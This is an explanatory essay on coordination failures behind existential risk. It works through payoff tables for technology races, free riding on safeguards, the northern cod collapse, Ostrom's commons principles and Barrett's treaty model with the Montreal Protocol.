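# Coordination failures as a source of existential risk: races, commons and the limits of individual restraint

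## How separate choices add up to a result nobody wants

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of prospects from which humanity never recovers. Researchers who study these risks worry mostly about human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered disease, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Many of these dangers depend on the choices of several governments or companies. Each can choose sensibly, given what it expects the others to do, and their combined choices can still lead to a disaster that every one of them would have made sacrifices to avoid.

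The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines existential risk to include extinction, futures in which people survive but never regain what they lost, and futures in which civilisation reaches its full technical powers and puts them to miserable use. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts the cases more simply into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a civilisation locked into a terrible form. A war that kills hundreds of millions falls outside the definition if the survivors can rebuild.

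Ord puts the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% were fairly typical, but that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. He was more confident that the risk comes mainly from future technologies, which humanity has no record of surviving. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred.

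A coordination failure is an outcome that every actor ranks below another they could have reached together. In Garrett Hardin's familiar example, herdsmen each keep adding animals to a common pasture until the grass gives out. Some writers use the term only for cases in which the better outcome would be stable once everyone had reached it. The broader sense also includes cases in which each actor would be tempted to abandon it. Many existential risks involve no coordination failure. An asteroid impact doesn't result from anyone's choices, and a sect that wants everyone dead would prefer extinction to the alternatives.

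### Two rivals and a dangerous technology

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the numbers. Two countries, A and B, can each race to build a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 10. If racing causes a disaster, each country loses 100 instead, whoever caused it.

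Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% with one racer and 8% with two. A lone racer can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the country that holds back can expect 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. When both race, the possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, so each can expect −0.08 × 100 = −8. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first.

| Risk 5% with one racer, 8% with two | B holds back | B races |
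| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −14.5 | −8, −8 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4.5 against 0) or races (−8 against −14.5). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets −8, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

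The prisoner's dilemma is the worst setting for unilateral restraint, which is holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same. If A drops out of the race, the risk falls from 8% to 5%, which is worth 3 to A. But A loses 9.5 by giving up an even contest, so it ends up 6.5 worse off, and most of the risk remains.

If the technology were more dangerous, with a 15% risk from one racer and 20% from two, the lone racer's expected payoff would fall to 0.85 × 10 − 15 = −6.5, and its rival's to −8.5 − 15 = −23.5.

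| Risk 15% with one racer, 20% with two | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −23.5, −6.5 |
| A races | −6.5, −23.5 | −20, −20 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 0 by holding back too and −6.5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −20 by racing too and −23.5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust game, stag hunt or assurance game, in which each actor prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, and to defect if it does not. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries hold back and get 0, and one where both race and get −20.

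Which of these outcomes the countries reach depends on what they believe about each other. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. A's expected payoff is then −23.5(1 − q) if it holds back and −6.5q − 20(1 − q) if it races. Holding back is better when 6.5q > 3.5(1 − q), or q > 0.35. A country that sees a 30% chance of its rival holding back will race, although it would much prefer that nobody did. A peaceful country will also race if it suspects its rival of making that calculation. The same suspicion drives the security dilemma, in which weapons that one state buys for defence frighten its neighbour into buying more.

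Verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, could therefore be enough to resolve a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma such as the 5% and 8% case, an agreement also needs some penalty or reward, because A prefers to race even when it is certain that B is holding back.

With a risk of 15% from one racer and 30% from two, the problem disappears.

| Risk 15% with one racer, 30% with two | B holds back | B races |
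| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −23.5, −6.5 |
| A races | −6.5, −23.5 | −30, −30 |

Holding back is now better than racing in both columns (0 against −6.5, and −23.5 against −30), so neither country needs a treaty, or any trust in the other, to hold back.

In all three tables, racing improves A's position in the contest by 10 whatever B does, from 0 to 10 if B holds back and from −10 to an expected 0 if B races. The chance that a single racer ends the contest in disaster reduces that gain to 9.5 when the one-racer risk is 5% and to 8.5 when it is 15%. A has to weigh this gain against the danger it adds by racing, which counts as a loss of 1 for each percentage point. If B is holding back, A adds the whole one-racer risk. If B is already racing, A adds only the difference between the one-racer and two-racer risks, which is 3 points in the first table, 5 in the second and 15 in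 the third.

So a government can sincerely believe that a technology is terribly dangerous and race all the same. It needs only to think that its rival will go ahead anyway and that a second racer makes things little worse. In the extreme case, where a second racer adds no danger at all, holding back against a racing rival never pays at any level of risk short of certainty. (Formal race models go further and let each racer choose how careful to be.)

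In a fourth case, one racer brings a risk of 5% and two bring 20%. Racing alone still yields 4.5, but if both countries race, each gets −20, which is worse than the −14.5 from holding back while the other races. Each country wants to be the only racer but will hold back if it is sure the other will race. This is the hawk–dove game, or chicken. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, uses it to model climate talks between the United States and China, in a version where there is a significant risk of human extinction if both carry on as usual. Each country then has a reason to wait for the other to cut emissions first, or to commit itself visibly to not cutting.

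The same chapter also models climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma and as a trust game, and leaves students to argue over which model fits best. Unlike the trust game above, this one arises because the countries care about fairness and reciprocity, so neither enjoys exploiting the other's cuts. Either fear or a concern for fairness can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each government does best to cooperate if the other does. But CORE Econ warns that two countries that judge each other by past behaviour may stay stuck in the bad equilibrium.

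Real rivals may disagree about the risks, and therefore about which game they are playing. Suppose A believes the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one side races and 8% if both do, while B believes it is 15% and 20%. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it expects a payoff of −23.5 from holding back and −20 from racing, so it races too, even though it believes this carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. One optimist is therefore enough to start the race, even if the more worried rival has judged the risks better.

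### Ten states and a safeguard

With more actors, the temptation shifts from beating a rival to letting someone else pay. Suppose ten states face a common danger, and each values its own survival at 100. Any of them can pay 8 for a safeguard, such as a network to detect new diseases, and each safeguard cuts everyone's risk by 5 percentage points. Ten safeguards cut the risk by 50 points, so it must start at 50% or more for all of them to have their full effect. That is far too high for most real dangers, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

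A state that buys alone pays 8 and gets a benefit of 5 (5% of 100), so it ends up 3 worse off, even though its purchase gives the ten states together a benefit of 50. The 45 that goes to the other nine is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor, and the buyer has no self-interested reason to count it.

| Other states that buy | Payoff to a state that buys | Payoff to a state that does not |
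| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 22 | 25 |
| 9 | 42 | 45 |

If all ten states buy safeguards, each pays 8, gains 50 in safety and comes out 42 ahead. But in every row, a state does better by 3 if it keeps its money. Free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, is therefore each state's best policy however many of the others pay. In the only Nash equilibrium, no state buys safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma again with ten players, and it arises without any state being hostile to another.

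Bostrom points out that avoiding an arms race, or giving up a dangerous line of research, may require every state to join, because "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration". If the safeguards in the example did nothing unless all ten states adopted them, free riding would be pointless, since a state that stayed out would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy. The game would become a trust game. Giving up 8 for a chance at a benefit of 50 makes sense only if the probability that all nine other states will adopt the safeguards is above 16%. If their decisions are independent, each state has to be about 82% sure of each of the others.

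### Why protection against existential risk falls short

Bostrom's explanation starts from the ten-state problem. Existential safety is a global public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Economic theory predicts that markets supply too little of such goods, since whoever pays for them captures only a small part of their value. Bostrom thinks this is true even of a large nation. A government can get round the problem within its own country by taxing everyone, but nobody has that power over countries. *Existential Risk* (2017), from the Global Priorities Project, points out that international law lets each state refuse an agreement, so a treaty cannot simply make free riders pay. States do sometimes choose not to free-ride, and the report cites the ozone treaty as proof.

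If this reasoning is right, states will buy too little protection, but not necessarily none. In the example, a state that valued its survival at more than 160 would buy a safeguard on its own, and so would every state if the price fell below 5. Bostrom notes that any country with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids without anyone else's agreement. Free riding is a less serious problem when a country's own share of the benefit is larger than the cost, as it may well be for cheap measures and big countries.

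Bostrom adds that most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival have not been born. They might be willing to pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more caution, but they have no way to do so. Even a world state, which would have no foreign free riders to worry about, might therefore spend too little. Suppose a safeguard cost 60 instead of 8. A single government for all ten states would weigh that against a benefit of 50 to its living citizens and decline, however many later generations stood to gain. The Global Priorities Project calls this temporal free riding, in which the living keep the savings while their descendants bear the risk. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord observes that most of the people affected by what governments do today cannot vote on it, and suggests legislative seats for representatives of future generations.

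The weight governments give to future generations also affects the race. In the two-country example, a disaster counted as a loss of 100 for each side, ten times the loss from being beaten in the contest. A government that gave real weight to future generations might count it as 1,000 instead. With the same risks of 5% and 8%, racing alone would then score −40.5, holding back alone −59.5 and mutual racing −80, so restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. The race is a prisoner's dilemma partly because the racers don't count most of the people who could be harmed.

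Reducing existential risk may also be worth the money to people alive today. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, draws on calculations by the economist Charles Jones about existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk is justified even with no weight on future generations. In his main selfish version, the figure is above 8%. These results depend on uncertain estimates of the danger and of what spending would achieve. If they are roughly right, people now alive are failing to buy protection that would be worth its price to them, and a lack of concern for future generations cannot be the only reason.

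Leigh adds that firms and governments have more incentive to invent more capable technologies than better safeguards, because capability brings its maker profit or strategic advantage, while a safeguard mostly helps others, including rivals. Without intervention, markets will therefore put too much effort into dangerous capability and too little into defence. Governments also get little political credit for prevention, because the only evidence of success is that nothing happened.

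Societies usually become safer by having accidents and then fixing what went wrong. Bostrom argues that this approach fails when a society cannot recover from the first accident. Precautions then have to be roughly right in advance, and he doubts that many institutions can manage that consistently. Ord told Fitch that the probability of such a disaster is also hard to estimate. Measuring a probability of about 1% by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten or so bad outcomes. No such record can exist for an existential disaster, so people must reason from indirect evidence.

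In the payoff tables, the difference between a 5% risk and a 15% risk was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and no government can measure such a difference by counting past extinctions. Rivals will therefore keep disagreeing in good faith about which table describes them, and each will also have a motive to believe the one that suits its plans.

People might learn from smaller disasters instead, and Bostrom allows that a major but non-existential catastrophe could one day focus attention on the risk. The record on pandemics is discouraging. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings, as the Australian Treasury lecture recounts, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. "Humanity mostly learns through trial and error," Ord said in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).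 He did not regard COVID-19 as a plausible existential threat.

Acting on foresight has its own dangers. Ord and Bostrom both warn that institutions that believe they must never fail may overreach, and Bostrom adds that speculative fears can serve as an excuse for aggression or an oppressive security state. In a trust game, a government that persuades its public and its rival that the other side is bound to race may push each side's confidence that the other will hold back below the 35% needed for restraint to be the better choice.

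## Shared pastures and fisheries

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage it does to the grass, so each keeps adding more animals. The British economist William Forster Lloyd had made the same point in 1833. Hardin, an American ecologist, was writing about population growth. He thought that people who had as many children as they liked were treating the earth as the herdsmen treated the pasture.

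Suppose ten herders share the land. One more animal is worth 100 to its owner but reduces the value of the grazing by 300, or 30 for each herder. The owner gains 70, the other nine lose 270, and the group loses 200. If all ten add an animal, each gains 100 and loses 300, a net loss of 200. A herder who alone holds back loses 270, so restraint leaves him 70 worse off, and the pasture still has nine extra animals on it. A single owner of all the land would stop adding animals once the damage from one more exceeded 100, but ten separate herders would continue until it exceeded 1,000, because each bears only a tenth of it.

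The herders face the same prisoner's dilemma as the ten states with their safeguards, except that the herders do harm for private gain, while the states fail to do good because of the private cost.

Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would make matters worse. If a government asks people to have fewer children for the common good, those who refuse will leave more descendants than those who agree. Suppose half of all couples comply and have two children each, while the other half have three. If children always make the same choice as their parents and marry within their group, those who comply shrink to about 12% of the population in five generations. Hardin allowed that parents might pass on this behavior through upbringing instead of genes. He also thought that people who complied would suspect others of taking them for fools.

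Hardin's argument has been a poor forecast of population. Children often don't copy their parents, and average family size has more than halved worldwide since 1968, in most countries without the coercion he wanted. The argument is more convincing for businesses. A fishing company that leaves fish in the sea earns less than its rivals and has less to spend on boats the next year, so careful firms may shrink even if restraint isn't inherited.

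Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He pointed out that society does not rely on appeals to responsibility to stop bank robbers, and he wanted coercion for other commons too, including mild forms such as taxes and parking fines. In the example, a fine of more than 70 for each extra animal would be enough to deter herders from adding any. All ten herders would vote for it, because each would then get 0 instead of −200. Dividing the pasture into private plots would also work. But Hardin saw that private property does little to prevent pollution, since a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream may think he has a right to foul the water.

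### The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a paper for Canada's Library of Parliament, reports that fishing crews took about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950 without any obvious sign of decline. Large trawlers then began to catch the fish offshore, where they gather to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) records that foreign fleets from twelve places, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, took nearly 690,000 tonnes of that year's catch. A fleet that held back mostly left more cod for the others to catch. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

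So far the history fits Hardin's account well. An international commission set quotas from 1973, but they were higher than the fleets could catch. In 1977 Canada claimed a fishing zone of 200 nautical miles, which on average contained 95–97% of the stock. Canada alone could now set the total catch and punish its own boats for exceeding it, roughly as Hardin had recommended, but the stock still collapsed in 1992.

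This happened partly because government scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod. They relied on two measures, the catch rate of commercial trawlers and research surveys. The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient, while the surveys always indicated fewer fish. The scientists usually chose a figure about midway between the two, although Baird and colleagues later admitted that they had no good reason to weight them that way. They later estimated the 1986 stock at only about 60% of what they had estimated in 1987.

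Owners of small inshore boats were catching less cod and blamed the trawlers. In 1986 George Winters, a scientist in the fisheries department, argued in an internal paper that the department had been overestimating the stock since 1977. Researchers at Memorial University in Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion in a review that the inshore fishermen's association had paid for. According to *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997), the official advisory committee agreed that boats had probably been killing cod at about twice the intended rate, but described the uncertainty as no worse than for other cod stocks. Department officials dismissed the university review as superficial.

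By early 1989 the scientists had changed their minds. They calculated that a catch of 125,000 tonnes would meet the government's own target of taking about a sixth of the fishable stock each year. The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, partly to "minimize job losses".

| Year | Lowest figure from the scientists (tonnes) | Minister's quota (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
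| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | 125,000 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 150,000 |

Others besides the minister resisted deep cuts. For 1991 the scientific committee calculated the 100,000-tonne figure but advised that so low a quota was unnecessary, and the officials and industry representatives who debated the quota never considered it. In February 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes. "We have been in this area before, and the fishery has recovered," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis*. He closed the fishery on 2 July. At the time, scientists estimated the spawning stock at 72,000–110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* reports that the closure affected some 40,000 fishers and related workers, nearly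 30,000 of whom lost jobs in Newfoundland and Labrador. The province's population fell by a tenth over the next decade.

The government blamed the collapse mainly on cold water. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, argues that overfishing was the main cause, because the cod had survived longer cold spells when cod were far more abundant. Foreign boats also kept fishing just outside the Canadian zone, despite an international ban there. Canada estimated that European Community boats took about 42,000 tonnes in 1991. The Community answered that it could hardly be expected to stop while Canadians were fishing the same stock.

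So the collapse was only partly a tragedy of the commons. Canada's zone removed most of the competition between national fleets, but ministers still had to choose between jobs now and fish later, and doubtful estimates let them hope for both. The number of registered inshore fishermen in the province rose from 14,000 in 1975 to 34,000 in 1980, which made every later cut more painful. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Northern Cod* (2005) contrasts Canada's response with that of Norway, whose government cut quotas sharply as soon as its scientists saw trouble in late 1986. The cuts worked, even though Norway shared the Barents Sea stock with Russia. A government's willingness to act early may therefore matter more than whether it has sole control of the stock.

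When the Canadian government closed the fishery, it predicted that the cod would recover by 1994. It reopened a small inshore fishery in 1998 and closed it in 2003, by which time the spawning stock in the main inshore area had fallen from 22,000 to 7,000 tonnes. Full commercial fishing resumed in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier, with a 70% chance that it is in the "healthy zone". The minister then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, as announced in the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

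Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the cod stock's healthy label comes mostly from lower benchmarks. The department's scientists concede that the benchmark changes have made the stock's status improve faster than fish numbers alone would justify, though their figures also show a real increase. They estimate a 44% chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 if boats catch about 64,000 tonnes a year, close to what Oceana expects under the new quota, and a 21% chance with no fishing.

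### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, accepted Hardin's logic for a pasture that anyone can use, but most shared pastures weren't open to everyone. She studied common-pool resources, which *Reformulating the Commons* describes as resources where one person's use leaves less for everyone else and keeping people out is difficult. Villagers who own a meadow together can decide who uses it and how much, whereas nobody owned the cod of the 1960s. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons.

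In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom looked for what long-lived arrangements for managing shared resources had in common. One of her cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, where in 1483 the inhabitants signed articles setting up an association to govern their summer pasture, forests and waste land. Her eight design principles applied there as follows.

| Principle | How it works |
| --- | --- |
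| Clear boundaries | Only citizens could use the pasture. An outsider who bought land in Törbel got no grazing rights with it. |
| Rules that suit the place and share costs fairly | A family could send up only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. Owners with more cows owed more maintenance work. |
| Users help make the rules | Cattle owners met every year to run the association and elect its officials. |
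| Monitoring | A local official looked for families with too many cows, and kept half of the fines he imposed. |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones, so one lapse doesn't turn a neighbour into an enemy. |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can get a quick local ruling on what a rule means. |
| Freedom to organise | Higher authorities let the users make and enforce their own rules. |
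| Nested layers | In a large system, small groups run their own part inside a bigger body. Törbel hardly needed this, but Ostrom found it among irrigation societies in the Philippines. |

The winter rule, recorded in 1517, illustrates why such arrangements last. Each family grew its hay on its own meadows, so the size of its private land limited its use of the shared land. Nobody had to calculate how much grazing the pasture could bear, and neighbours could easily count one another's cows.

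Ostrom did not claim that the principles guaranteed success. She also studied failures, including overcrowded fisheries in Turkey, and found that most of the principles were missing there. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. It also split three of them in two, separating, for example, monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource. Canada fell short on both kinds of monitoring in the 1980s. According to an earlier inquiry cited by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, the fishing industry misreported catches and dumped unwanted fish. Canada's scientists also overestimated the stock.

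This is good evidence about villages and local fisheries, but scholars chose which communities to study. Communities that already cooperate well may also find it easier both to adopt such rules and to look after their resource. Experiments can better separate the effects of the rules from those of the people who adopt them.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, put volunteers in groups of eight and gave each person tokens to invest over many rounds. A token in a private fund earned 5 cents. A token in the shared fund earned 23 − 0.25X cents, where X was the number of tokens the whole group had put there. Each extra token in the shared fund therefore lowered the return on all the others, just as an extra cow on a shared pasture leaves less grass for the rest.

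The group does best when its members put in 36 tokens in total. Each shared token then earns 14 cents, 9 more than it would earn privately, for a total surplus of 324 cents. But any player can gain by putting in a little more. In the Nash equilibrium, the eight players put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total. Each shared token then earns only 7 cents, and the surplus falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

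The researchers then let some groups talk, either once or before every round, though their agreements weren't binding. In other groups, players could pay a small fee to fine another player. These are the average surpluses, as a percentage of the maximum, when each player had 25 tokens a round.

| What the players could do | Surplus | Surplus after fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
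| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines they had voted for | 93% | 90% |

Without talk or fines, the players did even worse than the Nash equilibrium. Talk alone helped a great deal, which suggests that people keep some promises even when nobody enforces them. Fines alone barely helped, because players used up the gains by punishing one another, sometimes in revenge. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to back it with fines did best, but there were only a few of them, and groups that vote for fines may be more cooperative to begin with.

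The players did all this without a government, but an experimenter showed them what each person had done, collected the fines and made sure nobody could leave or wreck the game.

### How far the lesson reaches

Törbel's herders met again every summer, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even for selfish people. Suppose the ten herders in the earlier example agree to add no animals. One who cheats gains 70 that season, but if the others find out and abandon the agreement, everybody gets −200 in every later season. If the others are certain to find out, a herder does better by keeping the agreement as long as the chance of each further season is above 26%. If that chance is 90%, keeping it is better even when the others catch a cheat only 4% of the time. These figures make the threat look stronger than it is, since nine herders may not want to ruin their own pasture to punish the tenth,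 and a modest fine is a more believable threat.

Many global dangers don't recur the way fishing seasons do. If a state thinks one breach could give it a decisive advantage, the prospect of losing its rivals' cooperation afterwards won't deter it. The same is true if the breach might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Fear of the disaster itself may still deter the state, as in the riskier versions of the two-country race.

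A weapons programme in a laboratory is also much easier to hide than a cow on a mountainside. Even fishing boats can hide much of their catch. In 1991 the European Community reported a cod catch outside the Canadian zone that was about 40% below what Canadian surveillance estimated. Members of the fisheries organisation there could also exempt themselves from a quota by objecting to it. Törbel could fine its citizens, but countries must usually rely on a self-enforcing agreement, which each party finds worth keeping even though no higher authority can punish a breach.

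The number of countries may be less of an obstacle than it seems. There are nearly 200, but only a handful matter for some dangers. The effect of group size is also unsettled. Ostrom (2002) listed it among the unsolved puzzles of her subject, along with the effect of differences between members. A few powerful states might be able to watch one another as closely as villagers do. They would have more trouble than villagers with turnover, since an election or a coup can replace the people who made the bargain.

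Ostrom, Joanna Burger and three other colleagues considered global commons in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999). They thought local experience held useful lessons, but expected global commons to be harder to manage, partly because more people are involved, their cultures differ, change is faster and states can refuse any treaty they dislike. They also warned that people had always been able to learn from failed local experiments and move to other resources, but there is only one globe to experiment on.

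Ostrom was more hopeful in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a paper for the World Bank. A polycentric system is one in which many bodies, from cities to international organisations, each make some of the rules. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, so a city has reason to start before the world agrees on a treaty, and others can copy what works. She admitted that some of the gains could be lost as industries moved to places with weaker rules.

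This approach suits problems where every contribution helps a little. It is much weaker where, in Bostrom's phrase, "a single defector" can cancel everyone else's efforts. The experiments themselves can also be dangerous. Canada could try again after setting its cod quotas too high and reopening the fishery too early, because some cod were still alive. But if ten countries each tried out their own safety rules for a technology that could kill everyone, and each trial independently carried a 1% risk of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%, and nobody would survive to learn from it.

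## The ozone and climate treaties

Countries can try to make an agreement self-enforcing by threatening to stop cooperating if one of them cheats or leaves, though carrying out the threat may hurt them too. The economist Scott Barrett worked out when such threats are believable, first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and then, with a simpler model, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He concluded that a treaty can hold all the world's countries to full cooperation only when they have little to gain from cooperating. The climate treaties have mostly fit his conclusion, though the 1987 ozone treaty seems to contradict it.

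### Why only four countries join

Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut their emissions or carry on as before. Cutting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts is 2.5 worse off whatever the others do, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If all 100 cut, each gets 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the one with ten states and a safeguard, but with far more at stake.

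In Barrett's model, each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, choosing whatever is best for them as a group. Last, each outsider decides for itself and always chooses not to. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word.

If the treaty has k members, each gets k − 3.5 when they all cut and 0 when none of them does. Three members would each get −0.5 by cutting, so they don't cut, while four would each get 0.5, so they do.

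If three countries have joined, a fourth raises its payoff from 0 to 0.5 by joining, because the treaty then becomes worth carrying out. A fifth country would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member but already gets 4 as an outsider, so it stays out. None of the four members wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. The treaty therefore ends up with four members, which net 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders get 4 each without cutting. The world gains 386 in total, out of a possible 9,650.

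The countries might declare the treaty void unless all 100 join. Each would then have to choose between 96.5 and 0. But if 99 joined and one refused, the 99 could still get 95.5 each by going ahead without it, and they would get nothing by abandoning the treaty. The last country can work this out, so it has no reason to join. A threat to stop cutting is believable only if the countries making it would rather stop than go on, which in this example is true only for a group of three or fewer.

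Repetition could sustain cooperation among the ten herders, but it doesn't do so in the larger treaty. Barrett objects that if countries had threatened to abandon cooperation forever after a single breach, they would all gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. He therefore counts only punishments that the other members would want to carry out. With the numbers used here, full cooperation is then possible only among four or fewer countries.

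In the simple case where a cut benefits every country equally, the number of countries that join is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by the benefit it brings each country. With 100 countries and the benefit still at 1, raising the cost gives these results.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that join | Gain to each country if all 100 cut | Share of the possible gain achieved by the treaty |
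| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 19.5 | 20 | 80.5 | 20% |
| 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |

Every country joins when a cut costs 99.5, but at that cost a world in which every country cuts is barely better than one in which none does. If a cut cost less than 1, each country would cut for its own sake, without needing a treaty.

Real countries aren't identical, and they can make small or large cuts, so we shouldn't expect exactly four of them to sign a treaty. Barrett admits that his model explains little about partial cooperation. But his explanation for why countries stay out doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Outsiders already benefit from the members' cuts, and the members can't credibly threaten to take that benefit away.

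### How the ozone treaty changed the game

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once put in aerosol sprays, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

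Barrett argues that rich countries hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. A ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. This is the case in the example above where a cut costs less than 1. CORE Econ adds that substitutes for CFCs were already well developed, and that the benefits to large industrial countries such as the United States were much clearer than those of cutting greenhouse gases. It also helped that governments had relatively few CFC producers to regulate and watch.

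Poorer countries had less reason to give up cheap ozone-depleting chemicals, and production could move to any country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators addressed both problems by restricting trade between members and non-members and by helping poorer members pay for the switch to substitutes.

Trade restrictions can work even when cutting is expensive. In the earlier example with 100 countries and a cost of 3.5, joining makes a country 2.5 worse off, leaving trade aside. If an outsider loses 0.05 in trade for every country that has joined, then once more than 50 have joined, it loses more than 2.5 by staying out, so it joins too. If between 4 and 49 countries have joined, the next one still prefers to stay out. The trade restrictions therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which the treaty can settle at four members or at 100, depending on whether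 countries expect the others to join.

This arithmetic leaves out the trade that members lose by shutting out others, which could make them reluctant to carry out the threat. With CFCs, they had a reason to carry it out, because they didn't want their factories' business to move abroad. More generally, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that tying trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which countries can still get stuck in the bad equilibrium.

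India responded to both the restrictions and the money. It planned to make and use more CFCs and at first resisted joining. But its potential export market shrank as other countries signed, and the members promised to help pay for its phase-out. India joined in 1992, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The ozone treaty had all these advantages at once, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. If Barrett is right that the rich countries would have acted anyway, the restrictions and payments mattered most for countries like India. The Global Priorities Project cited the treaty as proof that states sometimes choose not to free-ride, but the rich countries weren't giving up much by acting. The treaty is better evidence that states can bring reluctant latecomers into an agreement that the biggest producers already want.

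The treaty's members have phased out more than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. By 2025 the amount of these substances over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The ozone layer heals slowly because the chemicals last for decades. The WMO takes its recovery dates from a 2022 scientific assessment and assumes that governments keep their current policies.

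| Region | Expected return to 1980 ozone levels |
| --- | --- |
| Antarctic | around 2066 |
| Arctic | by 2045 |
| Rest of the world | by 2040 |

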